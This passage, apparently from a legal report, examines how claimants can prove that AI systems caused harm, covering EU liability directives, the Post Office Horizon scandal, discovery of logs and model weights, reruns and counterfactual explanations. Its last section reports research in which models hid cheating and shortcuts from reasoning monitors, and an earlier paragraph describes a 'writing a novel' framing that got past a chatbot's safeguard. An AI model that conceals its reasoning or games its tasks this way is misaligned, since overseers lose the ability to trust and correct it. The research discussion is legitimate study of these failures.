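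The delay matters because one private party generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against another. An Austrian patient harmed in early 2027 by a newly released tool might have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. She might also be able to sue the state for her loss.

National laws may also differ, even though the directive is meant to prevent that. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the "excessive difficulties" requirement less strictly, which could make the presumption in Article 10(4) easier to obtain. The directive does not expressly allow this looser wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid. Finland will also keep refusing manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect.

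### The presumption that the EU abandoned

The Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have applied to deployers as well as developers and covered any kind of loss that national law compensates, which could include discrimination and lost income.

Its central presumption covered the link between the defendant's breach of duty and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The court would presume this link if it was reasonably likely and the claimant had shown that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant still had to prove that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the judge thought the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

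In the sepsis case, the family might have proved that the developer had not tested its update enough. The court could then have presumed that better testing would have led to an alert, the step Weil thinks claimants may be unable to prove. The family would still have had to prove that the nurse would have acted on the alert and that treatment would have worked.

The proposal had little support. The Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who had heard from many stakeholders that there was "no known case" outside the existing law. The Commission announced in its 2025 work program, which it presented as a way to reduce administrative burdens, that it would withdraw the proposal,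 and it did so that October. The reason it gave was "no foreseeable agreement", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*.

That reason was probably accurate as a political forecast. The argument about burdens is weaker, because the proposal set no rules for designing AI systems and would have applied only after someone had been harmed. The claim that existing law covers every case is true in the sense that a victim can always sue for negligence, but she may still be unable to prove her case. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, argued that without it companies would face 27 different liability laws.

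Voss and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei later asked the Commission to revive the proposal. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act contains no right to compensation. The product liability directive fills much of that gap, but it does not cover a rejected job applicant. It also does not cover someone harmed by a system that its developer was still testing, because a manufacturer is exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act to cover testing and development.

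### When English courts presume that the computer was right

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was operating correctly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, on the Law Commission's recommendation, because it was cumbersome and most computer errors were thought to be obvious. The older common-law presumption took its place.

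The Post Office was by then introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon recorded that money was missing from a branch, the cause could be theft, an honest mistake or a software error. The presumption allowed prosecutors to disregard software error unless the defendant produced evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010 and repeatedly asked for more of its data. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

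British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2019, after a group of branch managers sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in the system could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The Post Office's failure to disclose problems it knew about was also to blame, but the presumption let that failure go unnoticed for years because nobody had to show that Horizon was reliable before relying on it.

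In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the rule. As of early December 2026, no replacement is known to be in force. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had proposed in 2020 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs and error logs.

The English presumption that a computer was working properly fits AI poorly, even when nothing has broken down. Unlike a calculator, a fraud-detection model can run exactly as its developer intended and still give a wrong answer, such as flagging an innocent person. A court that presumes the model was working properly therefore still knows very little about whether its output was correct.

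### Should firms pay for harm they may not have caused?

German business groups object strongly to the directive's rules on proof. BDI (2026), the federation of German industry, argues that the rules put manufacturers at a disadvantage in a system that was balanced, and that they invite abusive claims. *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), from the chambers of commerce (DIHK), adds that the disclosure rules conflict with basic principles of German procedure and will force companies to keep elaborate records.

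The first complaint has some merit. Suppose that 100 patients die after the same fault suppresses an alert, that alerts would have saved 34 of them, and that no evidence shows which 34. Under the ordinary English rule, each family has only a 34% chance of being right that an alert would have saved their relative, so no family recovers damages and the developer pays nothing for the 34 deaths it caused. If the law instead presumes causation and the developer cannot rebut the presumption in any of the cases, it pays for all 100 deaths, including 66 it did not cause. In Germany, a general figure of 66% would probably not be enough to rebut the presumption.

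The usual reply is that the party holding the evidence should lose if the cause remains in doubt. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do, and this gap has long blocked claims. A presumption also gives developers a reason to keep logs and old versions of their software, because they would need these to rebut it. The rule is therefore partly meant to produce the record-keeping that DIHK complains about.

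That reply justifies a presumption about what the tool did, but it is a less convincing reason to presume what happened on the ward. The developer does not know how the nurse treated earlier alerts or how ill the patient was at 9 p.m. The hospital knows both, and the patient's family can usually get her medical records more easily than the developer can. Yet under Article 10(3), doubt about either the tool or the ward counts against the developer. The abandoned AI Liability Directive fit the argument better, because it presumed only the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output.

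## What can the parties obtain from the developer, and can the event be rerun?

Presumptions matter most when evidence is missing, but often the evidence still exists and the claimant only has to obtain it. The table lists what she may need.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Conversation or sensor logs | What the system received and produced, and when |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update came before the harm, and what an expert should test |
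| System instructions, which the company adds out of the user's sight | Whether the company told the model to behave as it did |
| Safety-filter records | Whether the company's software detected danger, and what it did next |
| Test results | How often the fault occurs, and whether more testing would have exposed it |
| Internal warnings | Which risks the staff foresaw |
| Source code | Where a fault lies, and how to correct it for a comparison |
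| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | How the model behaves when an expert reruns or alters it |
| Training data | Where a learned error may have come from |

The sepsis patient's family could probably prove the alleged fault from the logs, the version number and the test results. Training data would matter more to an applicant who says a hiring tool learned to mark down older people.

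Experts may also need to examine the system itself. With query access, they can send it inputs and read the outputs, which would be enough to run the patient's record through it. But they could not correct the fault and rerun the record unless the developer supplied a corrected version. With the code and weights, they could correct the fault themselves. Developers resist handing these over because a competitor could use them to copy the product.

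A company may instead offer to let experts inspect the material under supervision on the company's machines. OpenAI did this with its training data when The New York Times and other publishers sued it over copyright. According to the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the inspection took place in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops OpenAI provided, and required numerous trips across the country. A family with one claim might not be able to afford this kind of inspection.

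### What each side can demand

In American federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets parties obtain any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs what is at stake, how much the evidence would help, how much it would cost to produce, and which side already has access to it. The last factor usually favors people who sue AI companies. State courts, which have most of the chatbot cases, apply similar rules.

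A company generally cannot refuse to hand over evidence just because it contains trade secrets. It can ask for a protective order, which might let only the other side's lawyers and experts see the source code. In England, parties must normally disclose documents that harm their own case as well as those that help it, and a judge can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins.

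Claimants in much of continental Europe have had far weaker rights to obtain evidence. Article 9 of the EU's 2024 product liability directive now requires the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document, and can require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this.

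That penalty applies to evidence the developer has and withholds. If the developer deleted its logs before the family asked for them, they are no longer at its disposal, and the directive does not address that case. National law may cover it. German judges, for example, can ease the burden of proof for a party whose opponent culpably destroyed evidence. Living users can also get their own conversations more simply, because the GDPR entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them.

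### Documents but not code in *Lokken*

In *Lokken*, the families suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm obtained extensive information about the tool, but not its code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the insurer to produce documents about how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to name the people who developed it and hand over its AI Review Board's records on the tool. The judge refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules and source code because they were not relevant to the remaining contract claims.

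The refusal makes sense because the families' contract claim depends on who made the decisions, and the code would show little about that. If they had claimed that the forecasts were defective, UnitedHealth would have had a much weaker argument for withholding the code.

The order may also help the families build a comparison case. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The judge extended the period back to 2017 so that the families could compare the company's practices before and after, and cited a Senate investigation which found that its denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled. Other things may also have changed in 2019, such as the mix of patients. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, which could show whether the tool was the reason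 for the increase. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company received an extension to that date to hand over tens of thousands of documents.

### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

In *Benavides*, which concerned a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the claimants spent years trying to get a recording of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted.

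The claimants recovered the computers from the police in 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but that could have started a software update and put the recording at risk. The claimants' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the recording. Tesla later said the recording had been on its servers all along, although a Tesla engineer had testified that someone had probably deleted that copy.

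The recording showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the claimants' lawyer emphasized that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. At 62 miles an hour, the car would have covered 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so an alert at that point would probably have come too late for a man reaching for his phone. Even if the car had immediately braked as hard as police thought the Uber car in Tempe could, it would still have been going about 25 miles an hour when it reached the pedestrian. The claimants therefore needed to show that a better design would have made a difference earlier, or that a slower impact would have been less harmful.

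Judge Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to repay what the claimants had spent on retrieving it. Intent matters under Rule 37(e), the federal rule that applies when electronic evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it for a lawsuit, and it cannot be restored or replaced. A judge can then order what is necessary to cure the harm to the other side's case. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable, or decide the case against the party, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

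If the police had thrown the computers away, the claimants might have gone to trial without either the recording or an instruction to presume it was unfavorable to Tesla. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Twenty million conversations

The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how many conversations a court will order a chatbot company to keep and hand over. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. The publishers renewed their request, arguing that the company was deleting a significant number of conversations. In May, Wang directed OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even those users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

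OpenAI called the publishers' demand an overreach. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The company normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, and it has agreed with some business customers never to store their conversations. If a pharmacy runs its chatbot under such an agreement, a customer harmed by the chatbot's advice can get the conversation only from the pharmacy or her own device.

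In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale could not be proportional, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he considered the safeguards for users' privacy sufficient and found no rule requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. In March, Wang added 88 million conversations that predated OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

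The publishers want a large sample of conversations to learn how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. A bereaved family mainly wants one person's conversations, which is a far smaller request, but a large sample could help the family too. If dangerous answers became much rarer after OpenAI introduced a safeguard, that would be some evidence that the safeguard could have prevented such answers earlier. The comparison would be rough, because the model and its users may also have changed.

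In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting some after the preservation order, and wrongly told the court that it could not search its logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that Wang had already found that OpenAI's witness on these subjects was not properly prepared for his deposition. The publishers want her to treat as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a substantial scale, and to tell the jury so. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

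### Evidence in the ChatGPT injury cases

A California judge coordinated the ChatGPT injury cases partly to handle their shared discovery disputes together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). No known public order in that proceeding has given the claimants access to a model.

In the federal suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to keep most of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations secret. She made exceptions for chats about making weapons and explosives and for some narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts companies from disclosing users' electronic communications, but Corley held that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's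 ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling concerned what the public could see, not what OpenAI had to give the claimants.

Her reasoning could still help victims who never used the chatbot, because if the act did apply, a company could cite it to refuse a victim's request for the attacker's conversations. Suzanne Adams's estate complained in 2025 that OpenAI would not provide the full record of her son's chats. OpenAI has also gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

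Companies can demand evidence as well, and in a suicide case they may ask for the victim's medical and school records, private messages, search history and phone. If Adam Raine's phone showed that he had already read about the same methods on other websites, OpenAI could argue more convincingly that ChatGPT's information made no difference. The absence of such searches would help his parents.

Some requests have a weaker connection to causation. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked Raine's parents for a list of people who attended his memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. The attendees may know about other troubles in his life, but such requests could deter families from suing. A federal judge can also order a psychiatric examination of a living claimant whose mental condition is in dispute. In Europe, Article 9 gives defendants a right to relevant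 evidence from the claimant if they show that they need it.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Once an expert has the evidence, the obvious test is to rerun the event. This might be simple for the sepsis tool, because such tools usually give the same output for the same input. But the expert would have to restore the patient's record to its state that evening, since the laboratory has probably added the missing result by now.

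A chatbot usually picks each word or part of a word at random from several likely ones, so the same message can produce different answers. The answers can differ even with this randomness turned off. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, turned it off, gave a model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in groups whose size depends on traffic, and the group size slightly changed the model's arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers were identical. An expert can therefore remove this variation in a laboratory, but doing so does not show which answer a busy server would have produced at a given time.

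A transcript also omits part of what the model processed. The company's instructions come before the user's first message, and the software may add facts saved from earlier chats or the results of a web search. An expert who pastes the visible conversation into a new account is testing a different input.

The model may also have changed while keeping the same name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too agreeable. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so anyone who tested GPT-4o the weekend after it could have been testing a version he never used. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI may still have the weights, but experts can no longer test the model in the app and would need the company's cooperation or a court order. They would also need the instructions, filters and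 memory features that OpenAI had in place when Raine used the model. Anthropic, a rival developer, promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

Even a perfect copy of the system could not reproduce months of conversation without the user. An expert can give a corrected model the conversation up to a particular message and compare its next answer with the original. But if the answer is different, the user might have replied differently, and his later messages may no longer fit. Another AI model could simulate his replies, but they would only be estimates of what he would have written. Simulations of car crashes have a similar problem, because the recorded camera images stop matching the scene once the corrected software steers or brakes differently.

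### What repeated runs can still show

Running a preserved version of the system repeatedly is most useful when the dispute is about a single answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain message 5% of the time. A developer that tries the message ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting no dangerous answers, so ten safe answers would prove very little. An expert might run the message 1,000 times on the original system and 1,000 times with the safeguard the developer should have included. The table gives possible results for a strong safeguard and a weak one.

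| System tested | Dangerous answers in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 50 |
| With a strong safeguard | 4 |
| With a weak safeguard | 40 |

The strong safeguard removes 46 of the 50 dangerous answers, or 92%, so it would probably have prevented the one that the user received. The weak safeguard removes only 10 of the 50, or 20%, so a claim based on its absence would probably fail, even though the system with that safeguard answers safely 96% of the time. The rarity of dangerous answers in the original system would not help the developer much, because the transcript proves that this user received one.

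If the version of the system involved in the event no longer exists, the expert has to rely on similar versions, the developer's own tests or other users' conversations from the same period. A developer that discards a version after learning of a likely claim risks sanctions for destroying evidence.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep records before anyone sues. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

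These duties are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, and they will not cover most general-purpose chatbots. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For other high-risk systems, it lists the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but does not expressly require them to contain every input and output. The Act also does not require a provider to keep an old version in working order. Regulators can demand the logs, but an injured person has to seek them through Article 9 of the product liability directive or national procedure.

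Six months is also short compared with the time claimants have to sue. The directive generally allows three years from when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If the sepsis patient's family first heard about the faulty update a year after her death, the hospital might already have deleted the tool's log without breaking the AI Act.

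## Can an explanation of the model's output serve as evidence of causation?

Someone who cannot inspect an AI system may still be able to get an explanation of what it did with her data. Lawyers have paid most attention to the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the model's output. A bank might tell a rejected borrower that she would have gotten the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Such an explanation usually answers a different question from the but-for test, but the two sound similar enough that a claimant may want to offer it as proof of causation.

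### Four ways to pass

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the method its usual form. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the company having to reveal its model. A computer finds such an explanation by searching for an imaginary applicant, x′, who makes this sum as small as possible:

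λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The real applicant is x, the imaginary one is x′, f(x′) is the score the model gives the imaginary applicant, and y′ is the target, the score the real applicant needs. The first term is large when the imaginary applicant's score is far from the target. The second term, d, measures how much the two applicants' data differ. The computer raises the weight λ until the imaginary applicant's score is close enough to the target, which yields roughly the smallest change that would have been enough. To put changes in income and age on one scale, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data.

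Suppose a hiring tool gives 2 points for each year of experience and 5 for a certificate, subtracts 3 for each gap year, and passes anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with 8 years' experience, no certificate and one gap year scores 16 − 3 = 13. Several changes would have gotten her through:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| 12 years' experience | 24 − 3 = 21 |
| Certificate and no gap | 16 + 5 = 21 |
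| Certificate and 9 years' experience | 18 + 5 − 3 = 20 |
| 10 years' experience and no gap | 20 |

The programmer's choice of how to measure distance determines which of these the computer reports. Suppose gaining the certificate and losing the gap each count as a distance of 1. If applicants' experience typically varies by 4 years, 4 more years also count as 1, and the nearest answer is "12 years' experience". If it typically varies by only 2 years, the nearest answer is the certificate plus one more year.

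### Changing the applicant or changing the tool

All four answers are true, but they explain only why the tool gave its output. Legal causation depends on whether the harm followed from a breach or a defect. A court therefore usually has to consider what would have happened to the same applicant without the fault in the tool, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes what the same tool would have done if the applicant's details had been different.

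Suppose she spent the gap year in medical treatment and complains that the penalty for gaps was unlawful. The comparison case is the same applicant, scored without the penalty. She would have scored 16 and still failed, so the penalty did not change her result, even though two of the four answers mention the gap. For an applicant with 10 years' experience and one gap year, the same penalty would have been decisive, because removing it would have raised his score from 17 to 20.

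The two comparisons coincide when the wrong consists of a false input. If a background-check company invented the gap year and overlooked a certificate she really had, the true data give a score of 21. The counterfactual explanation is then direct evidence that the company's mistakes made her fail the screening. (If two companies had made one mistake each, she would need one of the tests for overlapping causes, because either mistake was enough to fail her.)

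She still has to prove that the screening cost her the job. If the employer hires one in ten of the people who pass, she would probably have been rejected later even if a corrected tool had passed her, so she can't prove this on the balance of probabilities. An English court willing to value the lost chance might award her about a tenth of what the job was worth, assuming her prospects were average.

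A counterfactual explanation can also help a claimant find the fault. In the sepsis case, an expert might discover that the tool would have sent an alert if the record had contained an abnormal result for the pending laboratory test. That would lead her to ask how the tool handles missing results.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European data protection law gives people some right to explanations of this kind. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent also showed that she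 had very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose much more so that CK could check its account. This included the formula, the value the company had given CK for each factor, and a list of the scores it had produced in the six months before and after hers. The company relied on trade secrecy.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. For profiling like this, the judges said, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes an answer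 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The judges considered what CK needed to contest the decision. They did not consider what would prove causation in a claim for damages, so the ruling gives little support on that question. But the contradiction in CK's file matters for both purposes, because a company can accurately explain a calculation other than the one it acted on. The judges said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the two results. A claimant's expert should likewise first check that the explanation covers the score that led to the refusal.

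Companies may object when claimants use the right of access to gather evidence. In March 2026, the Court ruled that a company may refuse a request for personal data as abusive if the person makes it solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe. The company in that case, a German optician, said the man regularly signed up for newsletters, asked for his data and then demanded money. A person who was actually refused a contract is in a much better position, especially since the judgment in CK's case lists compensation among the rights that access to data is meant to support.

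### Choosing among true explanations

The first objection to counterfactual explanations is that a single decision can have too many of them. An employer that expects a discrimination claim would rather cite the applicant's experience than her gap year, and it could do so without lying. With a model that has hundreds of inputs, it could choose from far more than the four answers above. In 2020, Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published software called DiCE that produces a varied set of explanations instead of one. That helps, but in a lawsuit it is simpler for the claimant's expert to run her own search for explanations.

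Another objection is that people's circumstances seldom change one at a time. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera gave an example in 2021 of a bank that adds a customer's salary to five times her savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. A customer with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The ordinary method tells her that she needed a salary of $100,000. But if her savings rise by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, $85,000 would have been enough, because her savings would then have been $28,000:

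$85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000

The same thing happens with the hiring tool. If the applicant had worked through her gap year, she would have avoided the penalty and gained a year of experience, for a score of 18. Whether 18 or 16 is the right figure depends on the wrong she alleges. If she is suing a driver whose carelessness put her in hospital for that year, the comparison is with a year of work, and the score is 18. If she is suing over the penalty, the comparison keeps the gap and removes only the penalty, so the score is 16.

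Karimi and his colleagues' method can handle such links only if someone supplies a model of how salary affects savings or how a gap affects experience. Opposing experts will disagree about that model. Writing the assumption down is still better than hiding it in a calculation that treats every input as independent, because a lawyer can then cross-examine an expert about it.

Companies might also manipulate the search. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how, using data on loans and violent crime. They trained models that appeared fair because a standard search found equally demanding changes for two groups of people. But when they altered a person's data very slightly before searching, the search found changes up to 20 times easier for some groups. An auditor who ran only the standard search would have missed this difference.

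This is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to know how a model treats groups. It matters less in an individual claim, because this manipulation affects which explanations the search finds, not whether they are true. Anyone who can send inputs to the model can test an explanation by entering "12 years' experience" and seeing whether the applicant passes. An expert can also start the search from many random points, which makes it more likely to find a hidden shortcut. She should avoid relying on software that the defendant wrote to explain its own model.

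### Can race or sex be changed by itself?

In a claim of intentional discrimination, the legal comparison changes a fact about the person. The Supreme Court in *Bostock* described the but-for test as changing one thing and checking whether the result changes, so an expert who changes only the applicant's sex seems to be doing just what the law requires.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, argued in 2019 that race cannot be varied in this way. The title of her article refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy wears makeup to pass as a white man, as if race were a surface that could be changed while the person underneath stayed the same. In her view, race consists largely of social facts, such as where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. If an expert holds all those facts constant and changes only "race", it is unclear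 what the expert has changed. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling something discrimination involves a moral judgment about how a society may treat a group, which a causal estimate cannot supply.

A court can accept most of this and still find the test useful. If a tool accepts a résumé under one name and rejects the identical résumé under another, the change of name caused the different result, however the court defines race. The judge or jury can then decide whether using the tool was discrimination. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran tests of this kind on three language models that match résumés with job descriptions. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%.

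Her argument is much harder to answer when the tool receives no name or other direct sign of race or sex. The hiring tool above has no field for sex, so an expert has no input to switch. Suppose the applicant took her gap year to look after a baby. To imagine her as a man, the expert has to decide whether he would have taken the year off too. The score stays at 13 if he would have and rises to 18 if not. The software can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what the law regards as part of being treated as a woman. Disparate impact claims avoid the choice by comparing groups of real applicants.

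### Changing the prompt

With a chatbot, an expert can change a detail in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. But a language model's answers can also change because of details that ought not to matter. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could alter one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That result was extreme and the model is now old, but an expert who changes a name to suggest a different race should still check how much the answers vary between two names that suggest the same race.

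Suppose a user told a chatbot that he was writing a novel, and it gave him dangerous instructions. An expert finds that the chatbot gives such instructions in 60% of runs with the remark about the novel and 2% without it, so the remark got around the safeguard. The developer will call that misuse, and the claimant will reply that anyone could have foreseen such a simple trick. Neither set of runs shows what a better safeguard would have done, because both test the system with its existing safeguard.

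Chance complicates these comparisons. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, a changed prompt may appear to produce a different answer when the real reason is luck. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems proposed a solution in 2024 called counterfactual token generation (a token is a word or part of a word):

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
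2. The software takes the logarithm of each probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the token with the highest total.
3. To find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, the expert recalculates the probabilities but keeps the same random numbers.

If nobody saved the random numbers the model used, an expert can estimate which ones would have produced the actual text, using a method that Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues developed. The method also works when the expert changes the model and keeps the prompt, which is the comparison a court more often needs.

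An expert can rerun an AI system with the original random numbers or with fresh ones, and the choice can decide a case. Suppose an answer begins with either "yes" or "no", and "yes" would be dangerous. The original system had a 5% chance of starting with "yes", and the safeguard that the developer left out would have cut this to 3%. With fresh random numbers, the corrected system answers "no" 97% of the time, so the safeguard seems almost certain to have prevented the harm. But the original system also answers "no" in 95% of such reruns, so nearly all of that apparent benefit is due to chance. With the original random numbers, the corrected system still answers "yes" in 60% of the situations where the original did. The safeguard would have prevented the dangerous answer in only 40% of them, so the claim would probably fail.

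Keeping the random numbers is fairer, since the dangerous answer did occur and the question is what would have stopped it. But this approach requires access to the model's probabilities, and Chatzi's team tested it on small open models. The result can also depend on exactly how the software turns probabilities into a choice, so an expert would have to find out which procedure the company used.

### When the model writes out its reasons

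Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and experiments have repeatedly found that it may not be. Lawyers will find the text tempting as evidence because it reads like a witness's account of why she made a decision.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

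In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks published the experiment most relevant to employment cases. They gave several leading models realistic details about an employer and asked them to choose interview candidates from résumés whose names suggested different races and sexes. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. A lawyer who read only the reasoning would have missed the difference, which an expert would have found by swapping the names.

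Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide such plans but often still cheated. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Claimants should ask in discovery whether a developer has penalized a model's reasoning, because if it has, innocent-looking reasoning from that model is poor evidence that nothing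 went wrong.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that some of these results come mostly from tasks a model can do without writing anything down. When a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing, the text is part of the computation, and the models they tested had difficulty hiding what they were doing. This is more reassuring for an AI agent that plans a complicated transaction over several hours than for a hiring model, which can easily reject a résumé without writing out any reasoning.

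Written reasoning is therefore more useful as evidence when it is incriminating. If a model wrote that an applicant was 58 and might soon retire, an expert can change the age in her application and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. If the model wrote only that she lacked leadership experience, her age may still have affected the decision. Chatbots tend to show users a summary of the reasoning, so a claimant may have to ask the company for the full version.

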